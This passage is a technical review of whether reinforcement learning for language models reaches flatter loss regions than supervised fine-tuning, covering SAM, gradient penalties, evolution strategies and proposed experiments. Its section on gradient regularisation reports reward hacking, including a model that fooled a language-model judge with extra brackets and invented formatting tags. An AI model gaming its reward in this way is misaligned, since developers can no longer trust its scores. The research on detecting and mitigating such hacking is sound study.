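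KL also does not determine how curved the loss is where training ends. For example, the KL between any two points on the curve ab = 1 is zero, no matter how much their sharpness differs. If reinforcement learning and SFT reached policies equally close to the start in KL but consistently differed in the curvature of the same loss, that closeness could not explain the difference in curvature.

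## Reinforcement learning that deliberately seeks flat regions

Researchers can test the role of curvature by adding a preference for flat regions to reinforcement learning and comparing the result with ordinary training. If the outcomes differ, the cause is either flatness or something else the added preference changes. The experiment can't show that ordinary reinforcement learning already prefers flat regions. A large effect would be weak evidence that it doesn't, because adding the preference probably helps less when training already has it. Geiping and colleagues' gradient penalty, for example, hardly helped SGD, which probably already has a similar bias.

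### From flat weights to robust actions

Several of these methods use an idea from continuous control, where an action is a list of numbers such as motor forces. In 2025, Hyun Kyu Lee and Sung Whan Yoon connected flatness in the weights with robustness to disturbed actions. Suppose a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(w) and a fixed spread. A small weight change e shifts the mean by about Je, where J is the matrix of derivatives of μ. This has about the same effect on the expected reward as keeping the weights fixed and adding Je to every action. So if no small weight change lowers the expected reward much, no action disturbance of this kind does either. Lee and Yoon used SAM to find such policies.

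*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is computed. The reward used in training is often a proxy for what developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, it comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Researchers usually assume that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(R*(a) − R*(b)), where R* is the true reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

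Suppose the true reward changes gradually, so that two responses within a distance δ of each other differ by at most Lδ. If the proxy rewards of two such responses differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about them. When a fraction P of the pairs that the policy produces are like this, the proxy's average log loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²P

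With Lδ = 0.5 and K = 2, people would choose the better response at most 62% of the time, while the proxy predicts at least 88%. If 10% of pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.013 nats. A flat maximum limits how fast the proxy reward can change near the policy's average action, so such pairs are rarer. Training for flat maxima should therefore keep the policy where the proxy is more accurate.

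This derivation needs continuous actions, but a language model chooses from a finite set of tokens. It also needs a distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps through the model's internal activity, but changing one digit can turn a correct proof into a wrong one. They accept that the true reward in reasoning tasks may not change gradually.

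Flatness in the weights can also be unrelated to the proxy. For example, if the policy's average action is ab, moving along the curve ab = 1 to a flatter point changes neither the policy's actions nor the proxy's accuracy.

### A gradient penalty in place of a KL penalty

Developers usually guard against reward hacking with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Let L be the negative of the expected proxy reward. The method computes the gradient g₁ from a batch of responses, moves the weights temporarily to w + εg₁, and computes a second gradient g₂ there from the same responses. It then returns to w and updates the weights with

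g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁)

The difference (g₂ − g₁)/ε is approximately Hg₁, where H is the Hessian of L. This product is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖². The setting γ controls the penalty's strength. The penalty adds little to the total training time because generating responses takes most of it. In one setup, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the weight update took 0.06 seconds without the penalty and 0.15 seconds with it.

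The table compares three versions of GRPO training for Qwen 2.5 models. The chat figures are win rates against reference responses, and the mathematics figures are accuracies on GSM8K. In the last two rows, another language model scored the answers during training.

| Task | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, trained reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
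| Chat, trained reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty made the largest difference with the language-model judge. Without any penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient grew as this began. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

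The gradient penalty raised final accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6% with a rule-based reward on harder mathematics problems. On the hardest fifth of the problems, accuracy without the penalty rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3%. With the penalty, it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues interpret the decline as a mild form of reward hacking, in which training concentrates on easy problems.

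The comparison with the KL penalty is fairer for chat, where the strength of each penalty was tuned, than for mathematics, where conservative values were carried over. The runs with the gradient penalty also used a larger step size (5 × 10⁻⁶ rather than 3 × 10⁻⁶), although both step sizes were also tried without a penalty.

The penalty described by the theory may not account for all of the benefit. In principle, g₂ should use fresh responses from the temporarily moved model. On a summarisation task, the version that did this reached a win rate of 53.0% at its best setting, while the version that reused responses reached 58.4%. Moving all the weights, instead of leaving the input and output layers fixed, lowered the best result to 53.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

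A KL penalty with resets also gives more direct evidence about curvature. Every 200 steps, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the model that the penalty refers to with the current one. After each reset, the gradient spiked and then shrank, and the sharpness and the reward model's error fell with it. All three might fall just because training is converging. But resets also raised the win rate of a model with a billion weights from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed strength of KL penalty matched this. In theory, the best policy after k rounds is the same as the best policy under a single penalty k times weaker, so the path that training takes must matter, possibly because of curvature.

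Taken at face value, these gains suggest that any flatness bias in GRPO is weaker than the one the penalty supplies. Testing whether GRPO has such a bias would require comparing curvature between GRPO and another method.

### Whether wide basins discourage reward hacking

If a hack depends on an exact string of brackets, small changes to the weights garble the string and reduce the reward. Training that seeks wide basins should therefore avoid such a hack, and the results with the language-model judge are consistent with this.

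Other hacks survive small changes to the model's weights. If a judge gives full marks to any long and confident answer, a model can exploit this in many ways, so a small change is unlikely to lose it the reward. The basin around this behaviour could be wider than the one around correct reasoning, where a single mistake loses the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exclude flat but wrong regions. They warn that it could even cause reward hacking in such cases, and that a small gradient would then be misleading, but they did not see this in their experiments.

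The two-answer policy with p = σ(ab) can have a small gradient even when it is hacking the reward. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 to the wrong answer, which the model chooses with probability p, and 0 to the right one. The squared length of the gradient is then p²(1 − p)²(a² + b²). For a given a² + b², this is largest at p = 0.5 and about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99. Penalising it can slow the model's move towards the wrong answer, but would slow a move towards a right answer just as much. Once the model hacks the reward nearly every time, the gradient is close to zero, so the penalty does little to discourage hacking. A small gradient is therefore not evidence of good behaviour, though a growing one may be a useful warning that behaviour is changing.

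### SAM and the diversity of correct answers

In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) used SAM for a different purpose. RLVR often raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. One explanation is that training favours correct solutions that were already likely and suppresses rare ones, so the model's answers become less varied.

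SAM can counteract this, as the three-answer policy from the previous section illustrates. The policy's two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. Under the exact policy gradient, the logit of the likelier correct answer rises by 0.16 per unit of step size and that of the rarer one by 0.08, so the gap between the logits widens at a rate of 0.08. SAM first moves the logits in the direction that lowers the reward. A move of length 0.5 reduces the probability of the likelier correct answer to 0.28 and that of the rarer one to 0.16, so the two probabilities are closer together when SAM computes its gradient. The gap between the logits then widens at a rate of only 0.067, about 16% more slowly, while the reward rises about as fast as under the exact gradient.

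For language models, Kim and colleagues derive a correction term that narrows the gap if it has the right sign. Their main proposition assumes that the accumulated correction outweighs the remaining terms, which to first order is the same as assuming the conclusion. Support for that conclusion therefore depends on their experiments.

They applied SAM on only some of the updates, typically every fifth or tenth, and made two other changes. The size of the uphill move depends on how hard the prompt is, and they subtract the mean from the gradient. The mathematics scores below are averages over five benchmarks:

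| Model and task | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, with SAM | 256 attempts, GRPO | 256 attempts, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 15.6% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 6.5% | 6.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 18.5% | 18.2% | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, programming | 56.7% | 54.5% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

SAM also improved the 256-attempt score by 1.2 to 3.4 points with two other versions of GRPO. These gains are small given the size of the benchmarks. For the first model, nearly all of the improvement comes from solving fewer than four extra problems out of the 90 in three years of the AIME competition. Over three random seeds, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 64.8 ± 3.7 and 67.3 ± 3.0.

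A simpler explanation for the programming result is that SAM only made the model change less. Before reinforcement learning, that model solved 42.3% of problems in one attempt and 91.5% in 256. After training with SAM, it scored between the starting model and the GRPO model on both measures. The mathematics results fit this explanation less well. With GRPO, the first model lost 6.3% of the problems it could originally solve and gained 5.4%. With SAM, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%, so it solved more problems than it had at the start. Comparing models at equal KL divergence from the starting policy would help separate these explanations.

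To check that SAM had made the landscape flatter, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured the average rise in the GRPO loss on a fixed batch of 32 prompts. The rise was 0.443 for the GRPO model and 0.060 for the SAM model. Applying SAM more often also raised the score for many attempts and lowered single-attempt accuracy, as one would expect if SAM caused both changes. But F-GRPO, a method that gives easy prompts less weight and does not target curvature, reached 50.3% on the Llama model, almost the same as SAM's 50.4%, so flatness is not the only way to preserve diversity. The noise measurement also does not show whether GRPO alone made the landscape flatter or sharper than it was at the start, or than SFT would have made it.

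### Earlier uses of SAM and smaller gradients

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied SAM to DPO in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. Later that year, Kim and colleagues described their own work as the first to use SAM in training a language model after pre-training. Their claim needs qualifying even for RLVR, because Ackermann and colleagues set both γ and ε to 10⁻³ in their mathematics experiments, which reduces the update formula to g₂. That is SAM's update, apart from gradient clipping and an uphill move whose length varies with the gradient.

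DPO is meant to make the preferred response in a pair more likely, but it can make it less likely. When training lowers the probability of an already improbable response, most of the freed probability goes to the model's most likely response, which may be neither of the two in the pair. Luo and colleagues analysed this effect in a linear classifier, where the error is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the training label. When a step makes a label less likely, the part of the error along an eigenvector with curvature λ grows by a factor of about 1 + cλ, where c is proportional to the step size. The error therefore grows fastest in the most curved directions. SAM reduces the factor to about 1 + c(λ − rλ²), where r increases with the length of SAM's uphill move. With c = 0.1, λ = 0.25 and r = 1, the growth per step falls from 2.5% to 1.9%.

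Luo and colleagues' version of SAM moves only the output layer, which adds 2% to 3% to the training time. With DPO on a dataset of conversations, it raised the win rate against the preferred responses from 56.4% to 60.5%. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, ordinary DPO lowered the refusal rate from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with SAM raised it to 75.4%. In a model with 7 billion weights, SAM reduced the Hessian trace by 11%, from 13,370 to 11,860, which may be too little to account for all of the improvement. Luo and colleagues also tried three lengths for SAM's uphill move but kept the recommended settings for DPO, so SAM had an advantage in tuning.

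*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and Le, 2025) uses "sharpness" in a different sense, to mean the length of the gradient, because the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights is approximately L + ρ‖∇L‖. A token to which the model assigned probability π contributes a gradient whose length is roughly proportional to 1 − π, so the method gives improbable tokens less weight in the GRPO loss to stop them dominating the update.

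This improved most results. On logic puzzles, average accuracy rose from 39% to 63% for a model with 3 billion weights and from 77% to 91% for one with 7 billion. On mathematics, the average score of a model with 7 billion weights rose from 39.0% to 43.1% with one training set and from 39.8% to 42.5% with another, although its score on one competition fell both times. The gradient also had fewer spikes during training.

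These experiments are weak evidence about curvature, because the gradient is zero at every smooth maximum, sharp or flat, and halving every token's weight would halve the gradient without moving the model anywhere flatter. Le and colleagues' theoretical bound contains a term that grows with the number of weights divided by the square root of the number of training samples. For a language model, this term is far too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Their method could work simply by making updates less erratic. It also reduces the influence of improbable tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues want to protect improbable solutions, so methods described in terms of sharpness can have opposite aims.

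### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) favour flat regions without computing a gradient or adding a penalty. At each step, the method makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and measures each copy's reward. It then moves the original weights in the direction of the noise that led to high rewards and away from the noise that led to low ones.

On average, this climbs a smoothed version of the reward. Let ε be a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one for each weight, and let σ be the size of the noise. To second order, the reward J of a noisy copy is

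J(w + σε) ≈ J(w) + σ∇J·ε + ½σ²εᵀHε

where H is now the Hessian of the reward. The middle term averages to zero. In the last term, the average of εᵢεⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal of H remains and

average of J(w + σε) ≈ J(w) + ½σ² × trace of H

The trace of the Hessian is negative or zero at a maximum, so sharp curvature lowers the smoothed reward. Of two maxima with equal reward, ES should favour the one with less total curvature.

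Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on four tasks. When they trained on one task at a time, 100 ES steps gave accuracies of 75.1% on Countdown puzzles (74.5% for GRPO), 72.4% on mathematics (68.8%), 68.1% on chemistry (74.9%) and 87.2% on reading comprehension (86.6%). With 300 steps, ES did better than GRPO on all four.

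They then trained on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps for each. The total weight change was 87 to 107 times as large with ES as with GRPO, and the two changes were almost perpendicular. Even so, accuracy never dropped sharply when they mixed the weights of the two final models in different proportions. By contrast, when Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of two RLVR models, the result did worse than either original.

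### A random walk through flat directions

Hoy and colleagues explain the long weight changes as a random walk. If a direction in weight space has no effect on the reward, the rewards carry no information about it, but ES still moves along it because the random noise in N copies does not cancel exactly. With an update size of α, each step adds a variance of about α²/N to every weight. If all d weights behaved this way, the squared length of the total change after T steps would be

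α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 4 billion weights, this predicts a length of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured lengths were 87.3 and 173.0. The part of the change that improves task performance is tiny by comparison, which also explains why the change as a whole is nearly perpendicular to GRPO's. The two solutions differ mostly in directions that do not affect performance, so mixing their weights does little harm.

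The random walk also explains why ES moved the weights in a flat direction. If almost every direction is flat for the task, a random walk moves mostly in flat directions, whether or not the smoothing has moved it to a region with a lower trace. The smoothing formula is only a rough guide here, because with σ = 0.0015 the noise added to each copy has a length of about 95, more than the total weight change after the first task.

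ES moved the weights in a flatter direction than GRPO did, but this did not protect the model's earlier abilities. When Hoy and colleagues moved the weights an equal distance along each direction, scores on other tasks fell more slowly along ES's direction, which resembled a random one. But ES had moved the weights about 94 times as far as GRPO. By the quadratic formula for forgetting, the curvature along ES's direction would have had to be about 8,800 times lower than along GRPO's for the two methods to do equal damage.

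After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 points with ES and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. During the later training, accuracy on Countdown, the first task, fell from 74.5% to 64.9% with ES, though this result varied widely between seeds. With GRPO, it rose slightly from 69.2% to 70.5%. On a test of following instructions, however, performance improved by 2.2 points with ES and declined by 1.3 with GRPO.

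ES drifted along directions in which the training reward was flat, but that reward did not measure general knowledge. Training on mathematics typically changed the model's responses to chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.31 nats with ES and only 0.01 with GRPO. A direction can be flat for one task and curved for another, so moving far enough along it will damage performance on the second task without lowering the reward on the first.

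## Experiments that could decide whether the analogy holds

ES and GRPO differ in how they estimate the gradient, how noisy their updates are and how far they move the weights, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. RLVR and SFT usually differ even more, in their loss, data, noise and step size. Five experiments could separate these causes. No published study appears to have carried out any of them in full, but several have done parts.

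### What the rival explanations predict

Gradient noise may determine which solutions training reaches, as it does in image classification, where small batches lead to lower curvature. The limit that step size places on curvature may matter more, as it does in full-batch training. The differences may instead depend on how close each model stays to the starting policy in KL divergence, with curvature playing no role. Or the differences may disappear when researchers compare models that have equal reward and were tuned with equal care.

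| Experiment | Gradient noise | Step-size limit | Closeness in KL | No remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise, same step size | Sharper solutions | Little change in curvature | No change at equal KL | No change |
| Longer steps, same noise | Little change in curvature | Flatter solutions, if training reaches the limit | No change at equal KL | No change |
| Fresh responses instead of fixed ones | The noisier runs end flatter | A difference only if some runs stay below the limit | Less forgetting, in line with KL | No difference |
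| Reward loss instead of imitation loss, same responses | The noisier runs end flatter | A difference only if some runs stay below the limit | No difference at equal KL | No difference |
| Lower curvature at equal KL and reward | Generalisation changes | Generalisation changes | No change | No change |
| Tracking preconditioned sharpness during RLVR | It can fall while below the limit | It rises to the limit and follows it | No prediction | No prediction |

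More than one explanation may be partly right. Noise or step size could also affect curvature without affecting generalisation, in which case lowering the curvature would not change generalisation. The LessWrong conjecture requires noise or step size to affect both curvature and generalisation.

### Changing the noise in RLVR

The proposed experiment varies the number of prompts per update and the number of responses per prompt, and compares the resulting models at equal reward. Its main difficulty is that AdamW hides much of the change in noise.

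Suppose an update uses b responses, the exact gradient is g, and the noise of a single response has standard deviation σ. When noise dominates, the batch gradient has length about σ/√b. AdamW divides by roughly this length, so an update moves the weights by about η whatever the batch size. The useful part of the update, along g, has length about η√b‖g‖/σ. A larger batch therefore makes the useful part longer without making the random part shorter. The number of updates needed for a given amount of progress is proportional to 1/(η√b), and each update adds a random movement of variance η², so the total variance is proportional to η/√b.

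Developers often raise the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) showed that this rule keeps both the useful and the random movement per response constant. A batch sweep that follows the rule therefore changes the step length but hardly changes the total noise.

The experiment therefore needs two series of runs. One increases the batch 16-fold at a fixed step size, which cuts the variance of the random movement to a quarter for the same progress and leaves the stability limit unchanged. The other also makes the step size four times as large, which keeps the noise constant and lowers the limit by a factor of four. Noise is the likely cause if only the first series changes the curvature, and the step-size limit is the likely cause if only the second does. Researchers should also record batch sharpness, because smaller batches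 can make training unstable at a lower full-batch sharpness.

Gradient noise also depends on how often the model succeeds, which is another reason to compare runs at equal reward. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a prompt's gradient variance from its success rate and its number of responses.

### What batch-size studies have found

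In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the second series. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with GRPO, using 64 to 4,096 prompts per update, eight responses per prompt and the square-root rule. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, accuracy followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the number of responses. Reaching 77% accuracy took about 123,000 responses with 128 to 1,024 prompts per update, and about 197,000 with 2,048 or 4,096.

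They also doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the step size. Reaching 77% then took about 205,000 responses, or 67% more. By the calculation above, this run had less random movement for the same progress, but they did not measure its curvature or test it on other tasks.

The matching curves are weak evidence against the noise explanation, because the square-root rule should have kept the noise constant. Training runs can also reach the same accuracy with different solutions, as Li, Wang and colleagues point out.

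They also varied the number of responses per prompt. At a fixed total of 1,024 or 2,048 responses per update, eight and sixteen responses per prompt gave similar learning curves and gradient lengths. Since halving the number of prompts made little difference, most of the noise probably came from the responses. However, their sampler favoured prompts that the model solved about half the time, which may have made the prompts unusually alike.

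In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) reduced the noise in another way. They compared GRPO with PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and uses its predictions as a baseline. For a model with 3 billion weights trained on mathematics, they tried batches of 4 to 4,096 responses with three seeds each. The best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO tied or led with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. For a model trained to operate a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with the smaller batches, and the methods were within 0.6 points of each other with batches of 2,048.

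A critic thus seems to help mainly when the gradient is very noisy. This would be expected if noise only made learning less efficient, but the study does not rule out an effect on the kind of solution. All runs on a task had the same number of updates, so those with larger batches also used more responses, and Wei and colleagues did not measure curvature. Their method could still be useful for the proposed experiment, because a critic that serves only as a baseline lowers the noise without changing the average gradient, the batch size or the step size.

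Very small batches can fail for other reasons. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) compares batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, and groups of 4, 8 and 16 responses. With batches of 64, every method collapsed immediately with a constant step size, but a short warm-up followed by a gradual decay prevented this. Every run in a sweep should therefore use the same schedule. Because the decay raises the stability limit, researchers should measure curvature before the decay as well as at the end of training.

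### How far RLVR is from an exact gradient

The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which the noise is as large as the exact gradient. If ν is the noise scale and B the batch size, the cosine of the angle between an unbiased batch gradient and the exact one is approximately

1/√(1 + ν/B)

Researchers can estimate ν without knowing the exact gradient. The squared length of a batch gradient averages ‖g‖² + V/B, where V is the variance of the gradient from a single response, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns, ‖g‖² and V. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) uses this method for language-model pre-training, with batches of 1 and 64 sequences, averaging over 4,096 batches. In GRPO, the smallest batch must be a whole group, because the responses in a group share a baseline.

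For a model with 1.5 billion weights, Li, Quan and colleagues found a noise scale above 60,000 responses at every checkpoint after the first few steps. They could give only a lower bound because the squared gradient length was within 4% of what pure noise would produce. Gradient lengths reported by Li, Wang and colleagues suggest a noise scale of about 30,000 responses for their larger model, though this estimate is rough because it compares separate runs. Doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 responses multiplied the typical gradient length by 0.82, whereas pure noise would have multiplied it by 0.71.

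With a noise scale of 60,000, a batch of 512 responses gives a cosine of 0.09. A cosine of 0.9 would take about 256,000 responses per update, more than twice as many as Li, Quan and colleagues used in a typical complete run, and a cosine of 0.99 would take about 3 million. Nobody is likely to train a language model this way for long, so the runs with near-exact gradients need a smaller task.

The same measurements can show whether RLVR or SFT is the counterpart of SGD. *OpenGNS* (2026) reports noise scales of up to a million tokens for GPT-style language models, tens of thousands of images for image classifiers and hundreds of images for diffusion models. At an average of 500 tokens per response, 60,000 responses would be 30 million tokens. This suggests RLVR is unusually noisy, but a fair comparison would require measuring SFT on the same model.

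### Crossing the data with the loss

The second proposal is to train models on fresh or fixed responses, with either a reward loss or an imitation loss. The reward loss must give wrong answers a negative weight, because otherwise it would be the same as imitation on fresh responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a version of this in their chemistry experiments but did not measure curvature. SimPO, the method they used to learn from wrong answers in fixed data, also differed from GRPO in the form of its loss. They chose it because simply raising the likelihood of good responses and lowering that of bad ones was unstable on fixed data.

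Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by saving every response from a GRPO run with its advantage, then training a new copy of the starting model on this log. If they keep the original order and settings, the copy should reproduce the original run. If they shuffle the log, the responses and advantages stay the same, but most of the responses no longer come from the model in its current state. They could also train two more copies to imitate only the correct responses, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. In the original order, the logged responses would gradually become less typical of the copy imitating them, so a separate imitation run would have to generate its own responses.

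Researchers would compare the models at equal reward, record each model's KL divergence from the starting policy and its noise scale, and measure the curvature of the same loss for all of them. If the reward and imitation losses lead to equal curvature on fresh responses, nothing specific to the reward gradient steers training by curvature, and the conjecture loses its basis. If the curvature differs at equal KL divergence, closeness to the starting policy cannot fully explain the curvature.

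### Changing the curvature at fixed KL and reward

The third proposed experiment tests whether curvature affects how RLVR generalises. One group of runs would lower the curvature with SAM, another with a gradient penalty and a third with larger steps. A fourth group could raise it by giving the gradient penalty a small negative weight. To match KL across runs, researchers would adjust the strength of a KL penalty during training so that every run reaches the same KL, say 0.5 nats, at the same reward. Selecting matching models after training would be easier but less reliable, because the selected runs might differ in other ways.

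If lower curvature matters, accuracy on new kinds of data should change in the same direction with every method that lowers it. If only SAM has an effect, the cause is more likely some other property of SAM. Kim and colleagues did part of this experiment by flattening the GRPO loss with SAM, but they did not hold KL constant.

The test should allow for an effect in either direction. Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained language classifiers, and found that regularisation could improve generalisation and reliability while increasing sharpness. They expect their findings to extend to reinforcement learning but have not tested this.

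### Tracking sharpness against its limit

The fourth proposal is to measure preconditioned sharpness throughout an RLVR run and cut the step size partway through. If the limit set by the step size constrains training, the sharpness should rise to it and stay there. After the cut, it should climb to a new limit, as in Cohen and colleagues' image experiments. If the sharpness stays far below the limit, the step-size explanation fails for that run.

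With weight decay of strength γ, the limit that Kalra and colleagues derive for AdamW is

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

With β₁ = 0.9, a typical weight decay of 0.1 lowers the limit by less than two, which is negligible because RLVR's small step sizes put the limit in the millions.

Critical sharpness would take little compute to track, and a value at the limit would be good evidence that training had reached it. But critical sharpness can be far below the largest eigenvalue, so a low value would be weak evidence that training had not reached the limit, especially if noise keeps the updates away from the most curved directions. Researchers would therefore have to compute the largest eigenvalue at a few checkpoints.

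The experiments would also need a reward estimate with the right curvature. Responses sampled from the current model can be reused to estimate the reward at new weights if each reward is multiplied by the response's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the current ones. At the current weights, the gradient and Hessian of this estimate are correct on average. GRPO usually applies a separate ratio to each token, which gives a different Hessian because it leaves out the interactions between tokens in the same response.

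Melo and colleagues estimated curvature only in the output layer. Li, Quan and colleagues instead inferred an effect of curvature from learning speed. They split each set of responses into eight updates and compared sets of 512 and 4,096 responses under the square-root rule. Training with the larger sets took 1.4 times as many responses to reach 15% accuracy at the smallest step size and 2.3 times as many at the largest. A quadratic model predicts this widening gap, because curvature cancels more of the progress from longer steps.

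They also examined when training collapses. Without clipping, a run with sets of 4,096 responses failed after 56 to 80 updates and one with sets of 512 failed after 648, but both failed after 30,000 to 50,000 responses. Across 21 runs, the number of responses before failure was roughly proportional to the step size raised to the power −0.7. The predicted power is −2 if the weights must wander a fixed distance at random before failing, and −1 if they move steadily in one direction, which fits better. Steady movement could still have carried the weights into a region where the curvature exceeded the limit, and tracking the sharpness would show whether it did.

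### Small tasks with an exact gradient

The fifth proposal uses tasks with so few possible responses that a computer can sum over all of them. One example is Shenfeld and colleagues' digit task, which has ten possible labels. A model that writes four symbols from an alphabet of ten has 10,000 possible responses, which is still manageable.

Researchers would train the same network with the exact policy gradient and with 1, 8 or 64 sampled responses per prompt. They would fix the step size in one series of runs and retune it in another, using both plain SGD and AdamW. Further runs would use SFT on a fixed set of correct answers, with either full or small batches. The network is small enough to compute the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and trace accurately. If sampled gradients lead to flatter solutions than exact gradients at equal reward and KL, sampling noise can influence which solution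 reinforcement learning finds. If the runs differ only in training speed, the analogy with SGD fails in the setting where it is easiest to test.

Wei and colleagues averaged about two million attempts to approximate the exact gradient in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and moving a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah. As attempts lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot. At a noise scale of 4,032, their largest batch of 65,536 attempts gives an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the exact gradient. They used these measurements to compare gradient estimates, not the curvature of the solutions.

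A positive result in a small task would be a reason to look for the effect in language models, whose responses are much longer, but it would not show that the effect is large there.

### Controls

Researchers should measure the curvature of the same loss for every model they compare. Cross-entropy on held-out web text is a good choice because none of the runs trains on it. Repeating the measurement on correct answers to the new task would show whether the result depends on the text. If the models differ in confidence, researchers should also normalise their outputs, since confidence alone can lower the curvature.

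*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids second derivatives by estimating the Hessian trace with the trace of the Fisher information, which is the average squared length of the gradient of a response's log probability. When computed on fixed text, this estimate is only as accurate as the model's probabilities, which SFT and RLVR may affect differently.

Researchers also need to check that reparametrising the model does not substantially change the curvature measure, because a measure that does change is unsuitable for comparing the models. In an attention layer, for example, they can double the matrix that produces the values and halve the matrix that reads them without changing any output. When comparing which weights changed, they similarly need to undo any rotation of the weights first.

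The models should train in 32-bit precision, so that rounding does not hide small weight changes. Rounding can also make the policy seem to have changed when it has not. Li, Quan and colleagues found that some tokens' probabilities appeared to change by 3% to 13% before any update, because the computer had grouped the responses differently in the two calculations.

Testing at least three base models from different families would help, because suitable settings vary widely between models. Li, Quan and colleagues found that a general-purpose Qwen model changed about ten times as much per update, measured by KL, as a mathematics model of similar size at the same step size. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials. The final tests should include new problems of the same kind, problems with changed rules, and unrelated tasks, since curvature could affect performance on one but not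 the others.

### How many runs each comparison needs

Let s be the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed, and D the difference researchers want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs per arm is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²s²/D²

If s and D are both 2 percentage points, n is 15.7, or about 16 runs per arm. If D is 1 point and s is unchanged, n is about 63.

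Most studies use far fewer training seeds. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) lists three. With three runs per arm and the same variation between seeds, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 6 points or more.

Training with each of two losses on both fresh and fixed data gives four groups of runs. Eight runs per group are enough to detect an average effect of 2 points from either the loss or the kind of data, because each comparison uses all 32 runs. Researchers would need about 32 runs per group to detect a 2-point difference in the effect of the loss between fresh and fixed data.

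A small study can easily miss a real difference, so the explanation that no difference remains needs its own test. Researchers would need about 18 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of showing that two equal methods differ by less than 2 points.

These numbers hold only if training does not collapse. Two of Li, Quan and colleagues' runs, identical except for the seed, ended at accuracies of 22.9% and 4.8% because the second failed late in training. The standard deviation of that pair is 12.8 points, which would raise the required number to about 640 runs per arm. Researchers should therefore choose settings at which collapse is rare and count any collapses as a separate outcome.

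### Where to start

Experiments on the small tasks would need the least compute, because researchers could train hundreds of networks on a single computer. For a language model, the cheapest option is to add curvature measurements to RLVR runs that are already funded.

The most decisive experiment would train models with each combination of the two methods' data and losses, provided researchers measure curvature on a common loss. The conjecture requires RLVR and SFT to reach different curvature for a reason other than their data or their distance from the starting policy, and no other proposed experiment tests this directly. If the curvature differed, the more demanding experiment that changes curvature at fixed KL would show whether the difference affects generalisation. If the curvature were equal, there would be no reason to run that second experiment.
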